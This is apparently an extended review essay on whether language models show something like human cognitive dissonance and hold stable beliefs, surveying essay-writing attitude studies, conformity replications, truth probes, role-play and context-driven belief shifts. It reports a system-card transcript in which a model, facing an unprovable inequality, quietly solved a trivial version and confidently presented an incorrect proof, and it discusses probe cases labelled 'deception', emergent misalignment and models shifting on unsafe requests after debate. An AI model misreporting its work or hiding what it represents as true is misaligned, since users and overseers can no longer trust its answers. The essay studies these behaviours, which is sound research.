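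The result may not show that choice is unimportant, because telling people they are free to refuse may not make them feel free, especially when a researcher is standing by with a request. Pauer, Linne and Erb addressed this weakness in the method in *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control* (2024), which Lehr and colleagues cite. A reanalysis could compare people by how free they felt instead of by the instructions they received.

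But this would give up random assignment, the main advantage of an experiment. Someone who half agrees with a position may feel freer when defending it and rate it more highly afterwards, without any dissonance. Blaming the instructions also raises doubts about earlier experiments, because if the standard way of offering a choice fails to make people feel that they have one, it is unclear what the experiments that used it were measuring.

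In the large replication, people's attitudes shifted whether or not they had a choice about writing the essay. GPT-4o's opinion also shifted even when it was ordered to write, which Lehr and colleagues considered atypical of people. They suggested that this part of the shift might come from the context window.

Together, the two studies suggest that GPT-4o matched the textbook effect better than people did. The comparison is loose because it draws on separate experiments with different tasks. The human participants argued against their own view on a policy, while GPT-4o wrote both for and against a politician about whom its ratings were mixed. If GPT-4o did match the effect better, one possible reason is that its training data included descriptions of experiments like these. The effect of choice would then be evidence of what psychologists have written about people rather than of how people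 behave.

### Newer models

A limited search found no repeat of the choice experiment on any model newer than GPT-4o, so its results describe one model in the autumn of 2024. Current models may behave differently, because in Wang and Koch's experiment GPT-5.4 was far less likely than GPT-4o to adopt a position labelled as its own earlier answer. If the essay effect depends on the same tendency to follow earlier text, it may be much smaller in newer models. However, a 600-word essay is more substantial than a one-line reminder, and could still shift a model's stated opinion when the reminder does not.

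## How far the pattern resembles human dissonance reduction

After GPT-4o wrote an essay about Putin, its opinion of him moved towards the essay's position, as people's opinions often do. But different processes could produce this shift in people and in models. Festinger and Bem disagreed about the process in people, and there are at least two more possibilities for language models.

### Four explanations

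Lehr and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o has a "functional analog" of human selfhood, though they leave open how closely its behaviour matches how people change their attitudes. On this view, something in the model functions like a drive for consistency, whether or not the model feels anything. If the term describes a real mechanism, some internal state should rise when the model faces a conflict, push its opinion in one direction, and fall once the conflict is resolved.

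Bem's self-perception theory needs no such state. A model could read its earlier words, infer what their writer thinks, and report that as its opinion. *A theoretical review of the Proteus effect*, a paper on how people's online avatars affect their behaviour, notes that psychologists came to see Bem's theory as suited to vague attitudes and Festinger's as suited to clear contradictions between belief and action. When GPT-4o had not written an essay about Putin, it rated his leadership near the middle of the scale, so Bem's theory seems the better fit, if either applies.

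A third possibility is that the model is staying in character. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) draws on work by Murray Shanahan and others on how readily language models adopt personas. If a model writes whatever its current character would write, and that character has just praised Putin, it has to rate him fairly highly to be consistent, whether or not the model has an opinion of him.

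The last explanation is plain conditioning, in which favourable text makes later favourable text more likely. Cummins and colleagues object to treating this as one theory among several, because "the context window is a fact, not a rival hypothesis". They are right that all four explanations work through the context. Plain conditioning becomes a testable rival only with the added claim that only the content of the text matters, not who wrote it or why.

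| | Analogue of dissonance | Self-inference | Consistent character | Plain conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice | Larger shift, mainly when the essay opposes the model's view | Larger shift, because a chosen essay is better evidence of an opinion | Larger shift if people behave that way in the training text | No systematic difference |
| Own or others' words | Own words matter more | Own words matter more | Words matter more if the character supposedly wrote them | Same text, same shift |
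| Discomfort-like state | Present, and causes the shift | Not needed | The character may express it, but it needn't cause the shift | Not needed |
| After the text is gone | Some trace, if the attitude has really changed | None | None, unless training has changed the character | None |
| Another justification | Smaller shift after anything that eases the conflict | Smaller shift if it explains the behaviour | Smaller shift if a person would react that way | No systematic difference |

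The character explanation is hard to refute because its predictions are based on people. It is easiest to test where people's behaviour differs from written accounts of it, or where an experimenter changes only the character.

### Choice, and recognising the experiment

GPT-4o's shift was about a third larger when it had a choice. This is evidence against the narrow form of plain conditioning, but it fits the other three explanations. People in the large replication showed no such effect, so GPT-4o may have been following descriptions of these experiments in its training data.

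Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, used other classic studies to test whether models behave differently when they know the experiment. One was Solomon Asch's experiment on conformity, in which a participant judges the length of lines after several accomplices have all given the same wrong answer. About a third of people go along with the group. Bose told some models that they were in a replication of the Asch conformity experiment and gave others the same task without any psychological vocabulary.

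gpt-oss-120B never conformed in 120 trials without the label, but with it the model conformed 83.3% of the time, sometimes stating the correct answer and then following the group instead. When Bose replaced the lines with strings of invented symbols and kept the label, the rate fell to 39.2%. Two Llama models almost never conformed either way.

Adding one sentence that described the model as warm, cooperative and keen on group harmony changed this. With that sentence and the label, Llama 3.3 70B conformed 46.2% of the time on the familiar task but only 3.8% on the invented one, which looks like recall of one famous study. The rates for gpt-oss-120B were 96.7% and 85.8%, so it seems to have applied the idea more generally. Both results fit the character explanation, but the sentence and the label also work as instructions. Bose acknowledges that the model might have inferred what to do just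 from the word "conformity" in the experiment's name.

The results don't show that GPT-4o recognised the essay experiment. Lehr and colleagues didn't name it, and in Bose's study even the textbook version of Asch's task had no effect without its name. None of the five experiments Bose completed was a standard test of dissonance. The closest tested the sunk-cost effect, the tendency to continue a failing project because one has already invested in it. Some psychologists explain this as a way of justifying the first decision. The model he tested, gpt-oss-120B, didn't show the effect. Bose is an independent researcher and ran four of the five experiments on that model alone. Researchers could settle the question for GPT-4o by running the essay experiment with and without its name, and again in an unfamiliar form.

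### Whose words they are

The evidence on whether authorship matters looks contradictory. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma stuck to its own first answer but not to one attributed to another model. Cummins and colleagues, however, found that GPT-4o's ratings shifted toward an essay's position regardless of who had written it.

The two experiments used very different text, though. Gemma's first answer was a number with no argument, so the visible answer mainly added the fact that Gemma had chosen it. A 600-word essay contains many claims about Putin, which can shift a rating no matter who made them. Both findings could be right if content has a large effect and authorship adds a smaller one.

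An experimenter could test this by having a model write essays, half by choice and half under orders, and then replaying each essay word for word in four new chats. The essay would appear in either the model's turn or the user's message, and in each position the prompt would attribute it to either the model or a stranger. The experimenter would then repeat the procedure with a one-sentence verdict on Putin in place of the essay.

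If plain conditioning explains the whole effect, all four versions of an essay should shift the ratings equally. If authorship adds something, the shift should be larger for text attributed to the model, and the difference should be clearest with the short verdict. If choice had an extra effect only for the model's own essays, that would favour an analogue of dissonance or self-inference. If the attribution had the same effect in either position, the model would be responding to what the prompt says about the author rather than to having written the text. That would fit the character explanation, though it could also be consistent with self-inference.

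### Training on someone's reactions

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) have already made part of this comparison in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*. They trained ten open-weight models on short reactions to everyday events such as a late bus. (This is a different Wu from the one who told models they had made the opposite choice.) Each set of reactions reflected one of six beliefs about oneself: being worthless, unlovable or incapable, or the opposite of one of these. Words naming the belief appeared in at most 1.2% of the replies.

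They then gave the models a questionnaire of everyday situations, with six possible replies to each, one for each belief. The questions they analysed covered things the training had not, such as coping, memory and explanations of events. Before training, the models chose any given belief 16.7% of the time on average, which is chance. Afterwards they chose the trained belief between 31% and 41% of the time. Training on neutral replies to the same events did not reproduce the shift. The effect also reached unrelated tasks. Models trained on the reactions of someone who felt incapable were three to six times as likely as models trained on the opposite belief to answer "I don't know" to factual questions they had answered correctly.

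This resembles what Bem described, with a general view of the self emerging from particular pieces of behaviour. To see whether it mattered whose behaviour it was, Wu and colleagues presented the same sentences in four ways. These are the average shifts towards the trained belief, in percentage points:

| Sentences presented as | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own replies | 22.0 | 19.2 | 18.9 |
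| The thoughts of someone called Sam | 16.5 | 15.6 | 15.4 |
| The model's own thought record | 13.8 | 12.8 | 11.9 |
| Examples on a therapy worksheet | 11.2 | 11.6 | 11.6 |

Sam's thoughts had at least three quarters of the effect of the model's own replies, so content accounted for most of the effect and authorship added to it, as the reconciliation of Kumaran and Cummins would suggest. The model's thought record had less effect than Sam's thoughts even though it was in the first person. Wu and colleagues therefore attribute the extra effect of the model's own replies to the model producing the words as its reply, not to the word "I".

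Other results fit self-inference less well. The models' judgements of Sam, and of a Jordan who never appeared in training, changed by nearly as much as their judgements of themselves. If the models had only drawn conclusions about themselves, their judgements of other people should have changed little. They seem instead to have learned a general outlook, which they applied slightly more to whoever's reactions they had trained on. That is closer to acquiring a character than to working out one's own opinion. Training also changes a model permanently, whereas GPT-4o's essay was only in its context, so the two effects may have different causes.

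### What lasts after the conversation

Wu and colleagues' models kept the trained belief even when given another role. Writing an essay in a chat has no lasting effect on the model, so any analogue of dissonance can change its attitude only within that conversation. This seems very different from changing a person's mind.

The difference may be smaller than it looks, because the human effect can depend on memory too. People who choose between two things they like about equally tend to rate the chosen one higher afterwards and the rejected one lower. Hagège, Chammat and colleagues (2018), in *Suggestion of self-(in)coherence modulates cognitive dissonance*, report that in their group's earlier work, both healthy people and patients with amnesia showed this change only for items they correctly remembered choosing or rejecting. They acknowledge that the role of memory is still strongly debated.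 If they are right, deleting a model's essay has roughly the same effect as a person forgetting a choice, and the main difference is that people usually remember their choices.

### Signs of discomfort

The closest anyone has come to observing something like discomfort in a model is in training runs. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), a report on the model's testing, describes "answer thrashing", in which a model's reasoning swings back and forth between two answers. In one transcript, the model calculates a triangle's area as 24 but keeps writing 48. It writes that this is an accident, then that a demon has possessed it. It finally derives 24 again but answers 48.

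The correct answer was 24, but training had mistakenly rewarded 48. Anthropic traced the wrong answer to a feature for saying "48" that was already active while the model was reading the problem. A second tool, which translates a model's activations into words, described 48 as the standard answer to a classic geometry problem. The model therefore had a conflict between an answer it had memorised and one it could calculate.

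It is much less clear whether that conflict came with anything like distress. A feature for panic and anxiety was active during thrashing, but also during many long chains of thought that expressed no distress. Anthropic estimates that it was active in about 0.5% of training episodes. A feature for frustration was active in some cases of thrashing, but also when the model was stuck on an integral. These observations are only correlations. To show that the panic feature affected the thrashing, Anthropic would have to suppress the feature and see whether the thrashing changed.

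In its system card for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview (2026), Anthropic estimates that thrashing occurs in around 0.01% of transcripts, about 70% less often than in Opus 4.6, which would put the older model's rate near 0.03%. The panic feature was therefore active in far more episodes than those that involved thrashing. Wrong labels don't explain every case of thrashing, because the model also thrashed over things like variable names in code, so Anthropic now suggests that memorised sequences of any kind may be responsible.

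In new evidence averaged over 40 cases, representations of stubbornness and outrage rose sharply when the model first wrote the wrong word, stayed high while it thrashed, and returned to normal when it recovered. Representations of calm and contentment did the reverse. An analogue of dissonance would have to follow this time course. But a model that is writing angry sentences probably represents anger whether or not it has anything like dissonance. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) also raises the possibility that such emotion patterns track the kind of situation the model is in instead of working as emotions.

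Thrashing also lacks the self-justification that makes dissonance reduction interesting. A person reducing dissonance would find some reason why 48 was right after all. The model wavered between the two answers and at one point proposed to accept 48 and move on, but it explained this by saying it was possessed, which is not a reason to think 48 is correct.

Another example in the same system card is closer to human dissonance reduction. Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to prove an inequality that can't be proved. A pattern for desperation rose as attempts failed, then dropped when the model switched to a trivial version of the problem with the free variables set to zero. It rose again when the model briefly expressed doubt that this would work. By the end, patterns for hope and satisfaction were rising as the model confidently presented an incorrect proof. This looks like relief from a convenient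 reinterpretation, but it is one transcript, and the desperation pattern might have dropped because the new task was easier.

A broader test found little defensive writing. A psychiatrist wrote 400 emotionally charged prompts to elicit eight psychological defences, including rationalisation, and 75 control prompts. A judge model found a defence in 2% of Mythos Preview's responses, compared with 15% for Claude Opus 4 and 4% for Opus 4.6. The judge was another Claude model. Each prompt also stood alone, so the test doesn't show how a model responds after contradicting itself.

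Models will also report conflict when asked. Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, gave GPT, Claude and Gemini models 50 paradoxical tasks, such as proving that 1 + 1 = 3 while confirming that it is false. Each task ended by asking the model to reflect on how far the puzzle influenced "any internal sense of conflict or dissonance, if at all". Before the task, some models had followed an instruction to focus continuously on their own focus. Others had written about Roman history or consciousness, or had received no introduction.

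A judge model scored the replies for self-awareness from 1 to 5, and the models that had focused on their own focus scored significantly higher than each of the other groups. Every group got the same closing question, so its wording doesn't explain the difference. But the question does introduce the idea of inner conflict, and the score measures self-awareness, not dissonance. The experiment also had no ordinary puzzles for comparison, so it can't show that contradiction produced the reports. Berg and colleagues chose paradoxes because people often feel dissonance when they wrestle with them, and a model trained on people's writing would have learned that association too. They accept that models may take such language from human descriptions of experience without representing it as role-play.

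### Agents built to have dissonance

If dissonance causes the shift, easing the conflict should shrink it. Matyas and colleagues tested this prediction after building agents that follow particular theories. They wrapped Gemma 2, a small model from 2024, in software that made it answer a fixed series of questions before each action.

The Festinger agent lists its attitudes, beliefs and behaviour and checks them for inconsistencies. If it finds an important one, the software records psychological discomfort. The model then proposes three ways to resolve the inconsistency and stores one as a thought. A second agent uses the psychologist Elliot Aronson's theory that dissonance arises when a conflict threatens someone's view of themselves as moral or competent. The Bem agent answers only three questions: what kind of person it is, what kind of situation it is in, and what such a person would do.

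Matyas and colleagues ran these agents, and Gemma 2 without the extra questions, through three classic experiments. In the first, participants choose between similar items. The second is Festinger and Carlsmith's boring task, with payments raised to $5 and $200. In the third, the experimenter assigns participants to eat a dead worm, makes them wait, then offers to let them measure it instead.

| Result | People | Festinger agent | Aronson agent | Bem agent | Gemma 2 alone |
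|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in rating of chosen item, hard choice | 0.86 | 1.18 | 1.55 | 1.45 | 0.20 |
| Rise in rating of chosen item, easy choice | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.29 | −0.5 | 0.02 |
| Enjoyment of boring task, small payment | 1.35 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 1.15 |
| Enjoyment of boring task, large payment | −0.05 | 0.09 | 0.39 | −0.02 | 1.33 |
| Enjoyment of boring task, no request to lie | −0.45 | 0.22 | −0.81 | −0.46 | 0.40 |
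| Ate the worm after being assigned to | 80% | 60% | 78% | 86% | 0% |
| Ate the worm with a choice from the start | 0% | 22% | 20% | 8% | 0% |

All three agents followed the main human patterns, but only because Matyas and colleagues kept adjusting the experiments until they did. At first, the agents treated turning pegs as meditation, so the researchers gave them a memory of finding it tedious. The agents agreed to lie because the experimenter seemed stressed, so the researchers repeatedly emphasised the money. Some objected to the worm experiment on ethical grounds. The researchers also told the Festinger agent in its instructions that people usually rationalise what they have done instead of reversing it.

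The success therefore shows that each theory can be written out as a procedure that produces the right behaviour, which is roughly what Matyas and colleagues claim. It doesn't show that language models have dissonance. Agents with and without a step for discomfort produced much the same ratings, so these results can reveal little about what causes the behaviour.

Gemma 2's results are more informative on their own. Its attitude to the boring task seems to have changed, although Matyas and colleagues write that it showed no attitude change in any condition. It rated the task 1.15 or 1.33 after agreeing to praise it for money, against 0.40 when nobody had asked it to lie. In people, a large payment reduces the shift because it is a good alternative reason for lying, but it did not reduce Gemma 2's. Plain conditioning predicts a shift toward the praise regardless of any excuse for lying. GPT-4o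 differed, since an order is also an excuse and reduced its shift. However, Gemma 2 is a much smaller model, and the researchers had tuned the experiments for the other agents.

Self-affirmation is the most useful test of relief. People who first write about a value that matters to them usually change their attitudes less afterwards, even though the writing does nothing to explain their behaviour. In the agents, self-affirmation initially increased attitude change, because reflecting on values gave them more to object to. After further tuning, it reduced attitude change in all three, but the Festinger and Bem agents needed a value that helped justify the task, such as helpfulness. Only the Aronson agent responded to an unrelated value. If an unscripted model also responded to an unrelated value, the result would be hard to explain by self-inference.

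### Reasoning towards a preferred conclusion

Dissonance reduction is one form of motivated reasoning, which is reasoning towards the conclusion one wants. Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, repeated four studies of political motivated reasoning on ten models, including GPT-4o mini, o3-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. In one of the original studies, people read about an energy law. Researchers told some of them that they would later have to justify their party affiliation, and this moved their opinions towards their party's position.

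Pate and colleagues compared the average opinions of models and people across the conditions of each study. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two lists rank the conditions identically and −1 if they rank them in reverse order. No model had a strong positive correlation with people on any study. GPT-4o mini had the best result of any model, 0.53 on the energy study, but scored −0.26 on another. Of the 40 combinations of model and study, 18 have no result because the model gave too few answers, including all of those for Claude Haiku 4.5.

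Pate and colleagues conclude that models don't reproduce human motivated reasoning. In the main tests, though, they gave the models no persona, so the models had no party allegiance to defend. Where the original studies split results by party, the team compared the models with Democrats because models tend to lean left, but leaning left is not the same as belonging to a party. The results are therefore good evidence against using these models as stand-ins for survey participants, but weaker evidence on whether a model will defend a conclusion it already favours, as Howe and Carroll's model did after training had rewarded that conclusion.

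## Whether a stable belief lies behind the contradictory answers

In the hiring example, the model argued for each applicant in turn. Neither reply shows whether it had a view of the applicants before the manager asked, so it is unclear whether the model was defending a conclusion it already favoured.

### What would count as a belief

In *Language Models with Rationality*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2023) define a model as believing a claim if it answers "yes" when asked whether the claim is true. By this definition, a model in one of their examples believes both that spiders give live birth and that they don't. Because the definition turns every contradiction into a pair of beliefs, it can't show whether a single belief lies behind the two answers. They also mention a stricter version, in which the model must also accept paraphrases of the claim and whatever follows from it.

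The philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) look inside the model instead. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, they ask whether a model internally represents claims as true or false, and whether it uses that representation when it writes. They propose four conditions for calling such a representation a belief, each a matter of degree. The spider answers illustrate each condition.

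Accuracy requires the representation to be mostly right about things the model should know. A probe should classify "spiders give live birth" as false, but one mistake like this wouldn't matter if it classified other well-known facts correctly. Herrmann and Levinstein include this condition because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why a model performs well.

Coherence requires "spiders give live birth" and "spiders bear live young" to get the same reading, and "spiders don't give live birth" to get the opposite one. It also requires that "giraffes and spiders give live birth" get no higher a probability than the claim about spiders alone.

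Uniformity requires that the same method of reading the activations work across subjects. If a probe works for animals but fails for cities and numbers, it may have picked up something specific to animals. Herrmann and Levinstein call this condition pragmatic because a model could track the truth in a piecemeal way that researchers have no systematic method of reading.

The use criterion requires the representation to influence what the model writes. In one of their examples, a model advises someone going out in the rain to take an umbrella. If researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, the model should recommend something else, such as a newspaper. For spiders, a similar change should affect whether the model tells a user to look for eggs.

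A probe can meet some of these conditions without having found a belief. For example, it might track popular opinion among Westerners. Most Westerners believe nearly all the settled facts that researchers use for testing, and popular opinion is fairly coherent, so the probe could do well on both accuracy and coherence. The spider answers are not coherent, but the four conditions apply to the representation behind them, which might still be.

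### Three explanations that look alike

There are at least three ways a model could come to give both answers. It may have a stable belief that spiders lay eggs and misreport it in one chat. It may represent the claim as true in one context and false in another, so that each answer is an accurate report. Or it may have no settled belief until the question arrives, and the details of the prompt then tip it one way. Other observations can help tell these apart:

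| Observation | Stable belief, misreported | Belief depends on context | No settled belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral version of the question | One clear answer | A default answer, which the context can override | Scattered answers or "I don't know" |
| Related questions in each chat | Support the same answer in both | Support whichever answer that chat gave | Support neither reliably |
| A truth probe in each chat | Same reading in both | Reading changes with the answer | Weak reading, or one that changes with trivial rewording |
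| A mild challenge to each answer | Model gives up the misreported one | Model keeps both while the contexts last | Model tends to follow the challenge |

Repeating the same prompt is of limited use in testing for a stable belief, because a model without one can still answer consistently. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet compared the release dates of *Taal* and an obscure Tamil film, it answered each wording of the question very consistently, but its answer reversed when the wording changed, and it didn't know the Tamil film's date when asked directly.

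In another example from Kassner and colleagues, with a clearer result, a model rejected the claim that heating ice will leave a puddle but accepted that heating ice makes it melt and that melting results in a puddle. Kassner and colleagues built a network of such linked claims and used a program to find the set of changes that would remove the conflicts with the lowest total penalty. In this case, the program reversed the model's answer about the puddle. This shows that most of what the model accepted on the subject supported the puddle claim, but not that the model believed it all along, because the program made the correction. Across three sets of questions, the method raised consistency by 8 to 11 percentage points without reducing accuracy.

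### When the probe and the answer disagree

Liu and colleagues made an early attempt to sort such cases using models' internal states, comparing a probe of those states with the outputs of GPT2-XL and GPT-J. They call a case "deception" when the probe was confidently right and the output confidently wrong. These cases, which were mostly rare, correspond to a misreported belief. In "confabulation", the output was confidently wrong but the probe was unsure, which looks more like a model answering firmly without a settled belief. They found that much of the probe's advantage came from better calibration, meaning that its confidence more closely matched how often it was right.

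They use "heterogeneity" for cases where the probe and the output are each better on different questions. To see whether the two held different information, they took a weighted average of their probabilities for an answer $a$ to a question $q$:

$$p_{\text{combined}}(a \mid q) = \lambda\, p_{\text{probe}}(a \mid q) + (1-\lambda)\, p_{\text{output}}(a \mid q)$$

On science exam questions, GPT-J's outputs were 84.1% accurate, the probe was 88.6% accurate, and combining the two raised accuracy to 90.5%. If the outputs were only a distorted version of the information the probe detected, adding them to the probe shouldn't have helped. On the other two datasets, however, the combination improved on the probe by less than half a percentage point.

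The comparison also favours the probe, which was trained on many labelled examples while the model was trained on none. When Liu and colleagues trained GPT2-XL on correct answers, its outputs beat the probe by 6.9 percentage points on the science questions and 4.0 on true-or-false assertions. A probe that outperforms a model without this training is therefore weak evidence that the model "knew" the answer and said something else.

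### Whether truth probes survive rewording

A probe that detects truth should reverse its reading when someone adds "not" to a sentence. Herrmann and Levinstein describe their earlier test of a published probe that had scored over 80% on common facts. When they added negated sentences, its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even when they had trained it on other negated sentences.

Whether researchers find a stable belief may depend partly on which layers of the model they examine. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained on simple statements were nearly perfect from the fourth layer of a model onwards. In layers 4 to 10, though, the same probes got negated statements almost exactly backwards, with an AUC near 0. In the middle layers they handled both kinds well. Early layers may represent something like whether "Paris" and "capital of France"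 belong together, and the model may account for "not" only in later layers.

Other rewordings are less of an obstacle for probes. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes trained on single facts also worked on pairs of facts joined by "and" or "or" in Llama 3.1 8B, though less well for "or". But *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), which covers 16 models, concludes that the usual probes, which can only choose between true and false, partly track features that merely correlate with truth, and that they transfer poorly. Probes with more than two classes did better. When a model gives contradictory answers, a true-or-false probe will indicate a belief even if the model has none.

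A model may also have more than one kind of confidence. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes a study by Kumaran in which models answered a question, stated their confidence, and later decided whether to give the answer or abstain. Stated confidence predicted that decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right, while adjusted token probabilities tracked correctness. Steering Gemma models along a direction for stated confidence changed how often they abstained. So the signal that guides the model's decision differs from the one that best tracks the truth, whereas a belief in Herrmann and Levinstein's sense should do both.

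### Whose belief is it?

Some researchers think it is a mistake to look for the model's own belief, because a model is always playing some character. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), by Murray Shanahan and colleagues, compares a chatbot to a player in 20 questions who never picks an object. As in the secret number game, the player puts off choosing and makes each answer fit the previous ones, and many objects remain possible until the end. They think the model similarly maintains a range of possible characters that fit the conversation, without committing to one, though they caution that it needn't represent these characters explicitly.

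On this view, contradictory answers may come from different characters, each of which is consistent. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) describes a recent version, the persona selection model, in which models constantly infer which persona best fits the context. The paper also mentions the philosopher David Chalmers's distinction between a model that merely plays a role and one that has realised it.

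The strongest reply is that a model's factual knowledge stays much the same whichever character it plays. Sturgeon and colleagues tested this by having Llama 3.3 70B and the much smaller Qwen 3 8B play 15 historical characters, including Darwin. For each character, they wrote false statements the character would have believed, such as that light waves travel through an invisible "aether", and false statements on the same topics that the character would have rejected. They then used a probe trained on ordinary true and false statements to measure how the models represented both sets.

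Instructions were enough to make Llama adopt a character's identity every time, but they hardly moved the probe. Even training the model on 300 answers in character had little effect. Sturgeon and colleagues also wrote a character's false belief into the model's turn, replied "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and checked whether the model defended it. In a separate test, they asked a question whose answer depended on the belief. The table shows the results for Llama on a scale where 0 is the probe's average reading for false statements and 1 its average for true ones:

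| Training | Shift of false claims towards "true" | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Deeper character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, here harmful medical advice, tends to become malicious on other topics. The last row isn't directly comparable with the others because it concerns different claims, and its probe figure covers only falsehoods such as denials of historical atrocities. Still, it shows that training can change what a model represents as true, so factual knowledge is stable across characters only if the character comes from a prompt or light training.

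After the lighter training, Llama often withdrew a false belief while staying in character. It still defended 65% of the true statements that the characters would also have accepted, so it wasn't just giving in to pressure. A stable belief behind the role should produce this pattern. The probe readings were weakly related to this behaviour. The model defended about 7% of statements whose reading was one standard deviation below average and 27% of those one standard deviation above.

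The evidence doesn't establish that Llama knew all along that these claims were false. The characters' false beliefs scored 0.43 on the scale after the lighter training, which had raised their score by only 0.05, so they must have started well above the average falsehood. The probe may be responding to how plausible outdated science sounds, and Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that it may track plausibility or coherence instead of belief.

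### Long conversations

A character that emerges gradually may have a deeper effect than one the user assigns. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested this mainly on Gemma 3 27B. They gave the model yes-or-no questions with each possible answer filled in, and trained a probe to separate the factual answers from the others. If $\phi(q, a)$ is the probe's score for answer $a$ to question $q$, the margin for a set of questions is

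$$\text{margin} = \sum_q \left[\phi(q, a_{\text{factual}}) - \phi(q, a_{\text{non-factual}})\right]$$

The margin is positive when the model's activations for the factual answers lie further in the "factual" direction than those for the other answers, and negative when the order is reversed.

An "opposite day" instruction and a couple of examples were enough to make the margin negative. The model almost certainly had not come to believe that sound travels through a vacuum, so the probe had probably found something closer to "the right answer to give here", which normally coincides with the truth. Lampinen and colleagues therefore retrained the probe with opposite-day examples included, so that it had to find a direction that still worked when the instructions reversed the answers.

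They then replayed two existing conversations as though Gemma had taken part in them. In one, a model discusses its own consciousness, and in the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. Even the improved probe's readings reversed on questions related to the conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are subjective experiences), but stayed roughly the same on basic science questions. The results were similar when Gemma held the consciousness conversation itself. When two models argued about whether they were conscious, the readings swung back and forth as the speaker changed.

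This looks like the second explanation, in which the representation changes with the context. The consciousness questions are a poor test because they have no agreed answers, but the chakra conversation included much more clearly false claims. A science fiction story had a much weaker effect when the prompt presented it as a story. That may explain why Sturgeon and colleagues found so little change. They told the model which character to play, whereas Lampinen and colleagues' conversations had the assistant make the claims in its own voice, turn after turn. The studies also used different probes and topics, so running both probes on the same conversations would give a better comparison.

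Lampinen and colleagues say their results fit the view that the model is playing a role the conversation suggests. But they warn that a direction may not keep the same meaning throughout a conversation, and they found that steering along the same direction could have very different effects at different points. A reversed reading could therefore mean that the model's belief has changed, or that the probe no longer measures belief. Herrmann and Levinstein left open how stable a belief must be over time, partly because researchers lacked good methods for tracking beliefs.

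What models say also changes as the context grows. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models about moral dilemmas and whether to comply with unsafe requests, had them debate another model for ten rounds, and asked again. In another test, the same models and two others read long political texts between two rounds of questions on issues such as gun control. To measure behaviour, Geng and colleagues gave the models tasks in which each option implied a position. These are the percentages of answers and actions that changed:

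| Model | Debate, stated | Debate, behaviour | Reading, stated | Reading, behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% | 13.5% | 10.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 40.0% | 18.4% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% | 12.2% | 9.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 17.8% | 6.7% | 15.6% |

GPT-5's figure doesn't mean that half of its beliefs are unstable. Geng and colleagues chose unsafe requests that one model accepted and another refused, so many of the questions were ones that models disagree on anyway. They also told each debater to take a side, so the set-up resembles the essay experiments. And a model that is almost evenly split on a question will often change its yes-or-no answer when simply asked again.

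The behaviour figures are harder to explain by a single belief. If one belief guided both statements and actions, they should change together, but after a debate Claude Sonnet 4's actions changed much more often than its stated views, and DeepSeek's changed much less often. Geng and colleagues suggest that task demands and safety constraints also affect actions, which could explain part of the difference without a second belief.

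Geng and colleagues then asked whether the models were responding to particular arguments in the texts or to the general slant. In a smaller test, they blanked out up to 200 of the sentences most relevant to each question. Grok 4 still changed its answer 83–90% of the time after reading conservative material. They conclude that the broader framing matters more than specific information. But the relevant sentences on their own also changed Grok's answers 77–90% of the time, so either the framing or those sentences seems to be enough. Because the answers still shift without the relevant arguments, the result fits the idea that the text suggests a character, who then has opinions on everything.

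### Asserting and believing

People normally take an assertion as a sign of what the speaker believes. The philosopher G. E. Moore showed how strong this link is with sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." Such a sentence could easily be true, since it often rains without the speaker knowing. But asserting it is absurd, because speakers who say that it is raining present themselves as believing it.

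Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested whether 12 models recognise that it is odd to assert something while denying that you believe it. Eleven were open-weight models from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families, and the other was Claude Haiku 5.5. The models read that Robin had sincerely said, for example, "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that", and judged whether this made sense. Overall, they accepted such sentences less often than ordinary ones but more often than outright contradictions, as people do.

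Models generally accepted paraphrases no more often than the original, so they weren't just reacting to a familiar string of words. But when Robin was reading "The side gate is closed" from a worksheet and adding her own comment, acceptance rose by an average of 53 percentage points with reasoning and 40 without. This is the right response because reading a sentence aloud doesn't commit anyone to believing it. The same setting raised acceptance of ordinary sentences by only 6 points with reasoning and 15 without.

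Zheng and colleagues then looked at whether the models reach these judgements by thinking about what a speaker would say. In a standard theory of how listeners interpret speech, the probability that a speaker who says $u$ is in situation $s$ is

$$L(s \mid u) \propto P(s)\,S(u \mid s)$$

where $P(s)$ is how likely the situation is beforehand and $S(u \mid s)$ is how likely a speaker in that situation is to say $u$. If a speaker would never say the sentence in some situation, a listener should rule that situation out, however common it is.

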